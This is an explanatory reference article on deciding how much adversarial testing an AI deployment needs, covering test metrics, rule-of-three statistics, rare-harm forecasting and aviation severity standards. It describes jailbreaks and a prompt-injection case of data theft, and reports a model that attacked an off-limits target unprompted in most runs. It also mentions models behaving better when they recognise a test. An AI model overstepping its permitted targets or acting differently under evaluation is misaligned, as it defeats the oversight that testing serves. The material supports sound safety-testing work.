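# What Should Determine How Much Adversarial Testing an AI Deployment Receives

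## What adversarial testing is and how its amount is measured

Adversarial testing is the attempt to make a system fail or do harm so that the people responsible for it can fix its faults. AI testers, or programs they run, usually give a system inputs chosen to draw out behaviour that its developer has tried to prevent, such as providing instructions for a weapon or making an unauthorised payment. Many writers call this red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, and the US National Security Agency brought the method to computer security in the 1980s. Few people in AI had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but every major developer now does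 some form of it.

An organisation that deploys AI has to decide how much adversarial testing to pay for, and one with several systems has to divide a budget among them. Making that decision requires a way to measure the testing and a property of each system on which to base the amount, and both are less simple than they look.

### How an exercise works

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes four steps in a typical exercise. The organisation assembles a team and sets objectives; the team writes and runs attacks; the team scores the outputs; and the organisation acts on the findings. Scoring usually yields a harm rate, the share of attempts under a stated procedure that produce a harmful result. Developers tend to call it the attack success rate.

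Before testing begins, the team needs a threat model, which CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes as an account of the system, its weak points and the situations in which they might matter. CSET compares choosing a threat model to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank gives them lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about people talking their way in, and either choice leaves the other weakness largely untested.

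Jailbreaks and prompt injection are two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a system reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from its user's task. In CSET's example, an AI office assistant with access to company files follows an instruction hidden in an incoming email and sends private data to the attacker.

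Adversarial testing can be done without an attacker, by putting a model in a situation where it would benefit from cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes hacking exercises that were close to impossible but had an easier, off-limits target nearby. Nobody asked the models to attack that target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

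### How it differs from other checks

Ordinary quality testing checks that a system works for people who use it as intended, for example that its answers are right and refunds reach customers. An adversarial tester looks for cases in which the system fails. The inputs need not look hostile. Ofcom counts it as adversarial testing when a tester asks a chatbot for innocent health tips to see whether it promotes eating disorders. The tester also changes the questions in response to the system's answers. A benchmark instead gives every model the same list of prompts, which makes scores comparable but makes the list hard to update when attackers change their methods.

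Capability evaluation measures what a model can do when skilfully prompted and given suitable tools, regardless of what its safeguards permit. The same tasks can be used for both capability evaluation and adversarial testing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol scored 83.6% on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI then attacked the fully safeguarded system with the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. Under this attack, the system solved 10.0% of the tasks in the first campaign and none after OpenAI strengthened the defences. The 83.6% score measures the model's capability, while the fall from 10.0% to zero shows only that the defences improved against that one attack.

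Monitoring means observing what happens when real people use the system. For Astra, OpenAI runs an automated monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. OpenAI also continues its automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release, so the release date does not separate testing from monitoring. Nor is all testing before release adversarial. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model answers the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations before it is released, and a classifier labels the results. OpenAI used this method to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. The forecast estimates how often trouble arises in everyday use, while a jailbreak campaign estimates how hard it is to cause on purpose, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Deployers need monitoring whatever testing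 they do, since, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, no amount of testing before release anticipates every problem.

Adversarial testing should examine the whole deployment, meaning a model together with its software, permissions, users and setting, including use inside the company that built it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable's classifiers detected cybersecurity work and passed it to an older model. Anthropic reported that Fable therefore performed about as well as the older model on such tasks. Testing only the shared model would have revealed little about what a member of the public could do with Fable. Majumdar and colleagues argue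 more broadly that most AI red teaming concentrates on models and neglects the systems around them.

### Measures of how much

Developers report the effort behind a test in several units. One is tester hours, which count human labour. Ofcom records that OpenAI had 50 specialists spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4, released in 2023, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. Another is calendar time. The same exercise ran for six months, which sounds like much more testing. A third is the number of attempts. In an early exercise, Anthropic collected nearly 40,000 attack prompts from 324 crowdworkers over eight months. Programs now write attacks far faster, and developers have begun to report computing power as well, in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the processors that run AI models. OpenAI converts its figures to "A100e" hours, which express the work as equivalent hours on an Nvidia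 A100 chip.

None of these units measures how skilled the attackers are. Pay is a crude indicator of skill. By Ofcom's figures, the GPT-4 specialists earned about $100 an hour and Anthropic's crowdworkers $15 to $20. But when Snap, the social media company, offered rewards for getting past the filters on its image tools, one of its safety staff was surprised that many of the successful hackers knew little about AI and succeeded through creativity and persistence.

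The testers' access matters at least as much. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see its classifiers' verdicts in real time, neither of which a real attacker would have. Testers can find more in an hour with this access, but their results are harder to use to predict real attacks, because a weakness they find in an afternoon might take a criminal weeks to find, or might never be found.

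Testers also differ in independence, from a developer's own staff through hired firms to public bodies and uninvited researchers. The four private firms that attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month belonged to a pool of testers who have worked with OpenAI over many launches. Such testers start out knowing things about its policies and safeguards that a newcomer would need time to learn. But a firm that hopes for the next contract is less independent than a government institute.

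### Four published amounts

The figures below all date from 2026. The figures for Anthropic's Fable 5 come from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a trade-press account of the launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models.

| System and attackers | Published amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, public bug bounty (SC Media) | About 100,000 attempts; an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
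| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated attackers (OpenAI) | Over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours | Best universal jailbreak cut from 10.0% success to zero |
| GPT-5.6, UK AISI (OpenAI) | Several rounds; jailbreaks "often developed within hours" | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attackers (OpenAI) | An estimated 200,000 A100e GPU-hours, for one part of the work | New jailbreaks found, and defences added against them |

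The two GPU-hour figures don't show whether OpenAI tested Astra more or less than GPT-5.6. Less testing would be alarming, since Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Astra's figure is less than a third of GPT-5.6's, but it covers only one measured portion of the automated work. Within that portion, it includes the computing used by the model under attack but not by the models attacking it. OpenAI also says its newer attackers find more with the same computing power.

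The number of attempts is no better a measure. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, which suggests either short prompts or a fair amount of automation. Anthropic also ran internal attacks on Fable 5 in which an automated attacker pursued a hacking task across 400 turns and could rewind whenever the defences blocked it. A developer could reasonably count that as one attempt, as 400, or as more if rewinds are included, and the harm rate would change with each choice.

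The GPT-5.6 rows show the largest gap between effort and result. OpenAI used the equivalent of one chip running for about 80 years and reduced the success of the best attack from that search to zero. AISI's testers, often within hours, built universal jailbreaks that appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. They were skilled and had seen the exact wording of the safeguard policies and the monitor's reasoning. Measuring both efforts on one scale would require a conversion rate between GPU-hours and hours of an AISI tester's time. No such rate exists, and any rate would change with each improvement in automated attacks.

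Money looks like the natural common unit, because somebody pays for all of it. Ofcom lists the main costs as staff time, outside testers, computing power and research into the harm in question, but found in 2024 that no firm published the full bill. Even a complete bill would not solve the problem, because the same sum buys more attack each year. So "twice as much testing" has a clear meaning only within one programme, where the target, the attackers' skill and their access stay fixed. Comparisons between deployments have to state the whole package: who attacked, with what access, for how long, and against which configuration. (How much a given number of failed attempts proves is a separate, statistical matter.)

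### Seven candidate variables

A scaling variable is a property of a deployment that an organisation uses to decide how much testing it gets. Seven are in common use or have an obvious appeal:

- Severity: how bad the worst plausible harm from a failure would be.
- Codebase size: how many lines of software surround the model or connect to it.
- Number of users: how many people use the deployment, as distinct from volume of use, the number of requests or tasks it handles.
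- Capability: what the model can do when skilfully prompted and given suitable tools.
- Autonomy: how far the system acts without a person approving its steps.
- Affordances: the tools, permissions, data and connections through which the system can affect the world.
- Strength of attackers: the skill, resources and motives of the people likely to attack it.

Some of these variables are easy to count, such as lines of code, while others call for judgement. To rate severity, for example, someone has to imagine the worst case and defend the guess. Ease of counting may explain why some organisations use a variable, but it is not evidence that the variable tracks risk.

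Four invented deployments illustrate the differences. Deployment A is a homework chatbot that can only talk. B is a customer-service agent that issues refunds in an online shop. C maintains the servers of a hospital group and works for hours unattended. D is a group of research agents inside an AI laboratory that run on the same cluster used to train the laboratory's models.

| | Model | Users | Surrounding code | What it can do |
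|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Homework chatbot | Strong, public | 50 million a week | 5,000 lines | Answer questions; no tools |
| B. Refund agent | Small | 200,000 customers | 2 million lines | Pay up to $50 without approval |
| C. Server-maintenance agent | Same as A | 30 | Less than B | Use administrator rights |
| D. Research agents | Laboratory's strongest, unreleased | None outside the laboratory | Less than B | Work on the training cluster |

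Testers would test these four differently. Students will try to jailbreak A for amusement. People who want money may target B by planting instructions in an order note or a complaint. C reads log files and error messages that an outsider could have written, so it is open to prompt injection even if all 30 of its users are honest. D has no outside users to attack it, so its testers would spend much of their time on situations where an agent might overstep on its own, like the planted target in the Astra exercise.

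Suppose the four owners share one testing budget and want a simple rule for dividing it. If they rank the deployments by amount of code, B comes first, with 400 times as much as A. If they rank by number of users, A comes first and D last. If they rank by capability, D comes first and B last, with A and C tied in between because they run the same model. C never comes first, although it is the only deployment where a single bad command could take a hospital's computers offline.

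## What more testing can show, and when it is worth paying for

A deployer dividing a testing budget needs to know what another thousand attempts would add. They can provide evidence about how often the system fails and reveal faults to fix. Both kinds of result become more expensive as testing goes on, and researchers have worked out roughly how fast.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to draw out a harmful response and none succeeds. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The testers can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

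Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Ten thousand would not be enough, since a system that fails at exactly that rate would still pass all of them 37% of the time.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the same rule when a feared side effect never appears in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also asks how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, a question that applies equally to AI.

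Independence is hard to achieve. Testers often write prompts in families, such as 25 variations on one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 attempts provide about as much information as 9,000 independent ones.

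The rule of three can be badly misleading. It would put the success rate of universal jailbreaks below 3 in 100,000, based on the roughly 100,000 attempts in the Fable 5 bug bounty. But bounty hunters build each attempt on the last, so there were far fewer independent trials. And anyone who does find a universal jailbreak can use it every time.

A clean run is also evidence only about the kinds of input that testers tried. Kaur compared two popular collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries were only ordinary conversation. Real attacks would make a more useful comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

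What a harm rate means depends on how it was measured. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers draw from, who or what judges the responses, and how many tries count as one attempt. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts for Claude 2, an early model. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure doesn't show how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to a user.

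### How much evidence to ask for

The 95% standard is a convention, and it takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Kaur asks instead how far a clean run should shift a tester's beliefs. The tester compares two possibilities: the system is unsafe, with harm rate p, or it is acceptable, with some lower rate. An acceptable system is more likely to produce a clean run, so a clean run lowers the odds that the system is unsafe. The number of trials needed to lower them by a chosen factor is

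n ≥ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

where:

- n is the number of independent trials, all of them clean;
- p is the harm rate of an unsafe system;
- r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of p, so 0.5 means that an acceptable system fails half as often;
- τ (tau) is the number by which the clean run must multiply the odds that the system is unsafe, so 0.1 means a tenfold cut;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

For a 1% harm rate, with r at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the formula gives 461 trials. It is an approximation for small p, and the exact version gives 458. Kaur calculates the other cases in the same way, again with r at 0.5:

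| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Trials to halve the odds | Trials for the 95% standard | Trials to cut the odds tenfold | Trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each row needs ten times as many trials as the row above, so any budget eventually runs out. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run cannot even halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and by the same formula a tenfold cut is out of reach below about 4.6 in 100,000. A large developer could presumably afford more than 100,000 trials, but a hundred times the budget would lower the boundary only a hundredfold. Kaur does not say that any particular harm,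 such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because the true rates are mostly unmeasured. For harms that do lie below it, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

How small should τ be? In section 4.6 of the paper, Kaur derives it from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

Here L is the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and O is the odds that the system is unsafe before testing. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should demand a τ of 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe system fails once in 100 attempts, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000.

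Severity matters mainly because people usually tolerate worse harms only at lower rates, so testers have to look for rarer failures. Its direct effect is surprisingly small. τ enters the first formula through its logarithm, so raising L from 100 to 10,000 at even odds only doubles the number of trials. But if people will accept a harm that is 100 times as bad only at a hundredth of the rate, p falls a hundredfold and the number of trials rises at least a hundredfold.

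### Better tests are worth more than extra trials

The number of trials matters less if each one distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur uses q₁ for the chance that a test procedure produces harm from an unsafe system, and q₀ for the chance that it produces harm from an acceptable one. A test that produces no harm multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

A skilled attack campaign might break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match this if it produced harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000 from an unsafe system and half that from an acceptable one. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third, and five such results lower them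 less than one clean result from the first campaign. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real campaigns.

If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the messages are not independent. To repeat the trial, a different expert has to start from scratch.

This reasoning helps explain why a few days with the UK AI Security Institute's testers might provide more evidence than months of public attempts. They broke GPT-5.6 in every round, so their failure to break a system would be informative. It would be more informative still if we knew how often they also break systems that are safe enough in practice. A developer can estimate q₁ by trying the procedure on a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. Estimating q₀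 is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

So far we have counted each attempt as either a success or a failure, which discards information about near misses. That information matters because failures too rare to observe in testing will still occur when the public uses a model on a large scale, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

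*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast rare harmful answers from the near misses in a small test. A language model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred prompts, keep the ten highest values, and convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score in a set should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

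To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tried the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, meaning the models before their training as assistants. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. Some forecasts missed by far more, which brought the average error across all settings to about fiftyfold. About a third of the forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk.

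Most of these probabilities were for one fixed sentence per substance, because the researchers could calculate those with little compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to divide a testing budget between a cheap attacking model and an expensive one. The forecasts led to the right choice in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. That rose to 79% in cases where the results differed by more than a factor of 100.

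The most important limit is that the simulated attackers did not adapt. All the prompts for a substance came from the same instructions to the same model, whereas a real attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. The method assumes that future prompts will differ from the test prompts only in number, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase.

Later work suggests that this assumption often fails. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real chatbot users, measuring the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One cause they identify is that the test set can miss a rare kind of prompt. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, they made specially optimised attacks 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained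 none of these attacks, so the line from the test set did not account for them, but a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. A newly invented jailbreak has the same effect. They propose retraining the model so that its worst cases follow the line, which cut the squared error about sixtyfold in the password game. They have tried this only on small models, and a model could learn to score well without becoming safer.

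*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate rare harms from fewer answers. The method alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collects that version's answers, and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe one. This gives about the same estimate as plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a harm rate of around 1 in 10,000 takes only 500 answers.

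They also showed that a single try can miss a lot. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording also mattered. For one request to Phi-4, another small model, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

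Kaur says that better methods of drawing out rare harms could move the boundary, and estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers moves it only partly. The method of Angell and colleagues measures how often a known prompt produces a harmful answer, but it cannot find prompts that nobody has thought of. It also requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which a shop renting a model from a developer does not have. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for a second, unsafe model by repeatedly shifting effort to half-written answers that look likely to become harmful. Their method still relies on signals from inside the model, so for now both methods are tools for developers.

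### Why each new fault costs more than the last

Testers also want to find faults, and some of the best data on this come from ordinary software. Fuzzing automatically feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) collected data from runs of two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, which took over four years of processor time in total. They simulated extra machines by speeding up the recorded runs, on the optimistic assumption that machines share all their findings instantly.

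Twice as many machines found the same flaws twice as fast, but finding more flaws in the same time was much harder because each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines. In an example by Böhme and Falk, a company stops finding flaws with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five more. An attacker would then need at least 250 million machines to find another five.

The explanation lies in how much flaws differ. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ, and there are S flaws in total, the expected number found after n inputs is

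S − Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A fuzzer will probably miss a flaw until the number of tests, n, approaches 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that a single test triggers that flaw. Soon after that, it will almost certainly have found the flaw. When a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are extremely hard to trigger, each doubling of n uncovers roughly the same number of new flaws. This pattern doesn't hold if all flaws are equally easy to find or only one is left.

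Böhme and Falk studied conventional programs, so their law applies to AI systems only if AI faults vary as widely in rarity. That seems likely, because the elicitation probabilities above range from near certainty to less than one in a million. If the law does apply, a little testing of every deployment finds many faults cheaply, and once the easy faults are gone, money is better spent on a better method of attack than on more machines. GPT-5.6 fits this pattern, since skilled people found jailbreaks that OpenAI's long automated search had missed.

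### When to stop

These results fit into a simple model of what testing is worth. The model is this reference's own simplification, not a published result:

expected harm = uses × share that are hostile or hazardous × chance of failure × chance nobody stops it × loss

The first term is the volume of use over some period, such as a year. A hazardous use is one that could go badly wrong without anyone intending it, such as a request to delete old files. The chance of failure applies to each hostile or hazardous use. The chance that nobody stops it depends on human approval, monitors and anything else that might catch the failure in time, and the loss is the average damage if nothing does. The seven scaling variables enter at different places:

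| Term | Variables that affect it |
|---|---|
| Uses | Number of users, through volume of use |
| Share hostile or hazardous | Strength of attackers, including their motives; affordances, through prompt injection |
| Chance of failure | Strength of attackers; capability, in either direction; possibly codebase size |
| Chance nobody stops it | Autonomy |
| Loss | Severity; affordances; capability |

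Testing and the repairs that follow mainly lower the chance of failure. They can also lower the chance that nobody stops a failure, if the testers attack the monitors and approval steps. The remaining terms determine how much a given improvement is worth.

Let K be the product of all the terms except the chance of failure, and let F(h) be the chance of failure after h hours of testing and repair. One more hour prevents harm worth K × (F(h) − F(h + 1)). The deployer should keep testing as long as that amount exceeds c, the cost of the hour and its repairs. Owners who share a fixed budget should give each hour to the deployment where it would prevent the most harm.

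Suppose deployment B, the refund agent with a $50 limit, handles 2 million requests a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attempted fraud. Suppose also that after one hour of testing, a fifth of those attempts still fool the agent and 60% of the resulting payments go undetected. The expected loss is 2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.6 × $50, or $12,000 a year. If the chance of failure is inversely proportional to the hours spent testing, a second hour halves it and a third brings it down to a third of its original level. This is roughly what happens if faults follow Böhme and Falk's pattern and customers run into them in the same proportions as testers do. The second hour then prevents $6,000 of losses, the eighth $214 and the ninth $167. If an hour costs $200, the owner should stop after eight.

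If the agent could pay out $5,000 at a time, the same calculation would give 77 hours. A hundred times the loss justifies only about ten times the testing, because few users will ever hit the faults that remain late in the process. This holds less well against determined attackers, who search for rare faults and use them repeatedly, so a rare fault can still do a lot of damage. If every fault that an attacker could find is equally damaging, the best number of hours rises in direct proportion to the possible loss. In real deployments, it probably rises faster than the square root of the loss but more slowly than in direct proportion.

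The model has other weaknesses. It treats the terms as independent, although attackers prefer targets where the loss is large. It uses an average loss, which is a poor guide for an organisation that one failure could destroy. For harms below Kaur's boundary, nobody can measure the chance of failure well enough to apply the stopping rule. A deployer can still reduce the other terms, for instance by removing a permission or requiring a person's approval, and an hour of that work may do more good than another hour of attacks.

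### Four marks of a good scaling variable

Few deployers could fill in every term of the model before testing, so they need something simpler to go by. A good scaling variable has four marks:

- It predicts harm. Deployments that score higher on it should cause more expected harm, whichever term of the model it acts through.
- It predicts harm that testing can remove. Some systems do damage while working exactly as their owners intended, and others have risks too rare for any affordable test to reveal. A variable that picks out such systems may be a good reason to restrict them or cancel them, but it is a poor reason to buy more testing.
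- The deployer knows it before testing starts. The chance of failure would be an excellent guide if it were not the thing that testers are trying to find out. Forecasts of how many people will use a new product can also be badly wrong.
- It is hard to game. If a rule counts users, a company can split one product into two. If it counts lines of code, engineers can move some of the code to an outside supplier. Taking away an agent's power to make payments would also lower its score on a rule based on permissions, but in that case the company has actually made the system safer.

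## Severity of the worst harm

Engineers were using severity to decide how thoroughly to check software long before language models existed. Aviation relies on it almost entirely, so aircraft software is the best example of how such a rule works.

### From consequence to workload in aviation

Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard takes the severity of a failure as given. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), stress that a separate safety assessment has to settle it first. The whole procedure has four steps:

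1. Engineers carry out a hazard analysis, which lists what a system does and how each function could fail.
2. They assign each failure to one of five categories, known as failure conditions, according to its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it.
3. The worst failure condition to which the software could contribute sets its level, from A to E.
4. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a result to demonstrate, for example that the source code does what the detailed requirements ask.

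Software that moves an aircraft's elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch it up or down, could put the aircraft into a dive with a wrong command. That failure condition is catastrophic, so the software is Level A. Software that plays films on the seat-back screens can fail without affecting safety, so it is Level E and has no objectives to meet.

| Level | Failure condition | Worst effect | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
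|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Much smaller safety margin or much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published sources disagree about the last column. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, which is three more at every level from A to D. The NASA study points to the lower figures. It finds 13 more independence requirements at Level B than at Level C, which fits both counts, but it also finds three objectives about liaison with the certifying authority that are identical at every level. Those three probably account for the difference, and they don't need an independent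 check (one done by someone other than the author, though possibly from the same company). *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a guide from another toolmaker, LDRA, leaves the liaison table out of its list of tables in the standard that contain independent objectives.

Higher levels also require more thorough tests. Suppose a line of code raises the spoilers on the wings if the wheels are turning and the throttle is closed, or if the pilot pulls a lever. At Level C, the tests must make the program execute every instruction, so one test that raises the spoilers is enough. At Level B, they must also make the whole condition false, which takes a second test. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three parts can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests in total.

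Severity has a much larger effect on the failure rate that aviation tolerates. Rapita Systems gives limits of 1 in 100,000 for major failures, 1 in 10 million for hazardous ones and 1 in a billion for catastrophic ones, usually measured per hour of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating the catastrophic limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Nobody can test for that long. Aviation reached Kaur's boundary long ago, and its regulators instead accept evidence about how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the software.

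The levels in the table are based on experienced people's judgement, not on a measured relationship between severity and the effort it deserves. Level A has fewer than three times as many objectives as Level D, although it guards against far worse harm. The number of objectives is only a rough guide to effort, since some take far more work than others. Holloway and Graydon report that members of the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why an objective belonged at a particular level.

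Still, moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, while twelve more objectives need an independent check. This suggests that when the stakes are highest, aviation mostly adds independent checking.

### Cars add exposure and control

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from 1, for light or moderate injuries, to 3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Controllability runs from 1, if almost any driver could avoid the harm, to 3, if many could not. A rating of zero on any scale means the event needs no safety level.

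The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding them up gives the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9, 8 and 7 mean C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. (The letters run in the opposite direction from aviation's.)

A power steering fault that jerks the wheel round at motorway speed scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for difficulty of control, which puts it at the strictest level. A fault that could be just as deadly, but only in a very rare situation that most drivers could handle, scores 3, 1 and 2 and gets no special treatment.

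In the model of expected harm above, exposure affects the number of hazardous uses, and controllability affects the chance that nobody stops a failure. Aviation can leave both out more safely than the car industry can. An airliner's critical software runs on every flight, so exposure varies less, and the failure conditions already partly account for whether the crew could cope. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, also considers how much control the software has, in addition to severity.

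### Definitions of severe harm in AI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53, a law that places duties on developers of the most advanced models, sets a much lower bar. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

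- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with creating a chemical or biological weapon. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft set the first figure at more than 100 people instead of 50. The legislature could have defended either number, since nothing about catastrophes makes 50 the right one.

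OpenAI now uses both thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The two thresholds differ by a factor of at least 40 in deaths and at least 200 in money. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also leaves serious injuries out of its paraphrase of the California definition, so an accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would be large enough for the California definition but not for OpenAI's version.

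Both definitions also imply a dollar value for each casualty. If 50 casualties are as bad as a $1 billion loss, each casualty counts as $20 million. Anyone who ranks deployments by severity has to use some such value, even if they don't choose it deliberately.

These definitions identify only the worst harms and don't rank the rest, whereas aviation grades everything down to a changed flight plan. A crash that killed 40 people would be catastrophic in aviation but would fall below SB 53's threshold. Deployment B, the refund agent, falls far below both thresholds whether it can pay out $50 or $5,000 at a time, but its owner should test it much more if it can pay out $5,000.

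### Three premises

The argument for letting severity set the amount of testing goes like this:

1. The amount of testing should follow the expected loss.
2. Severity dominates the expected loss.
3. A deployer can judge severity before testing starts.

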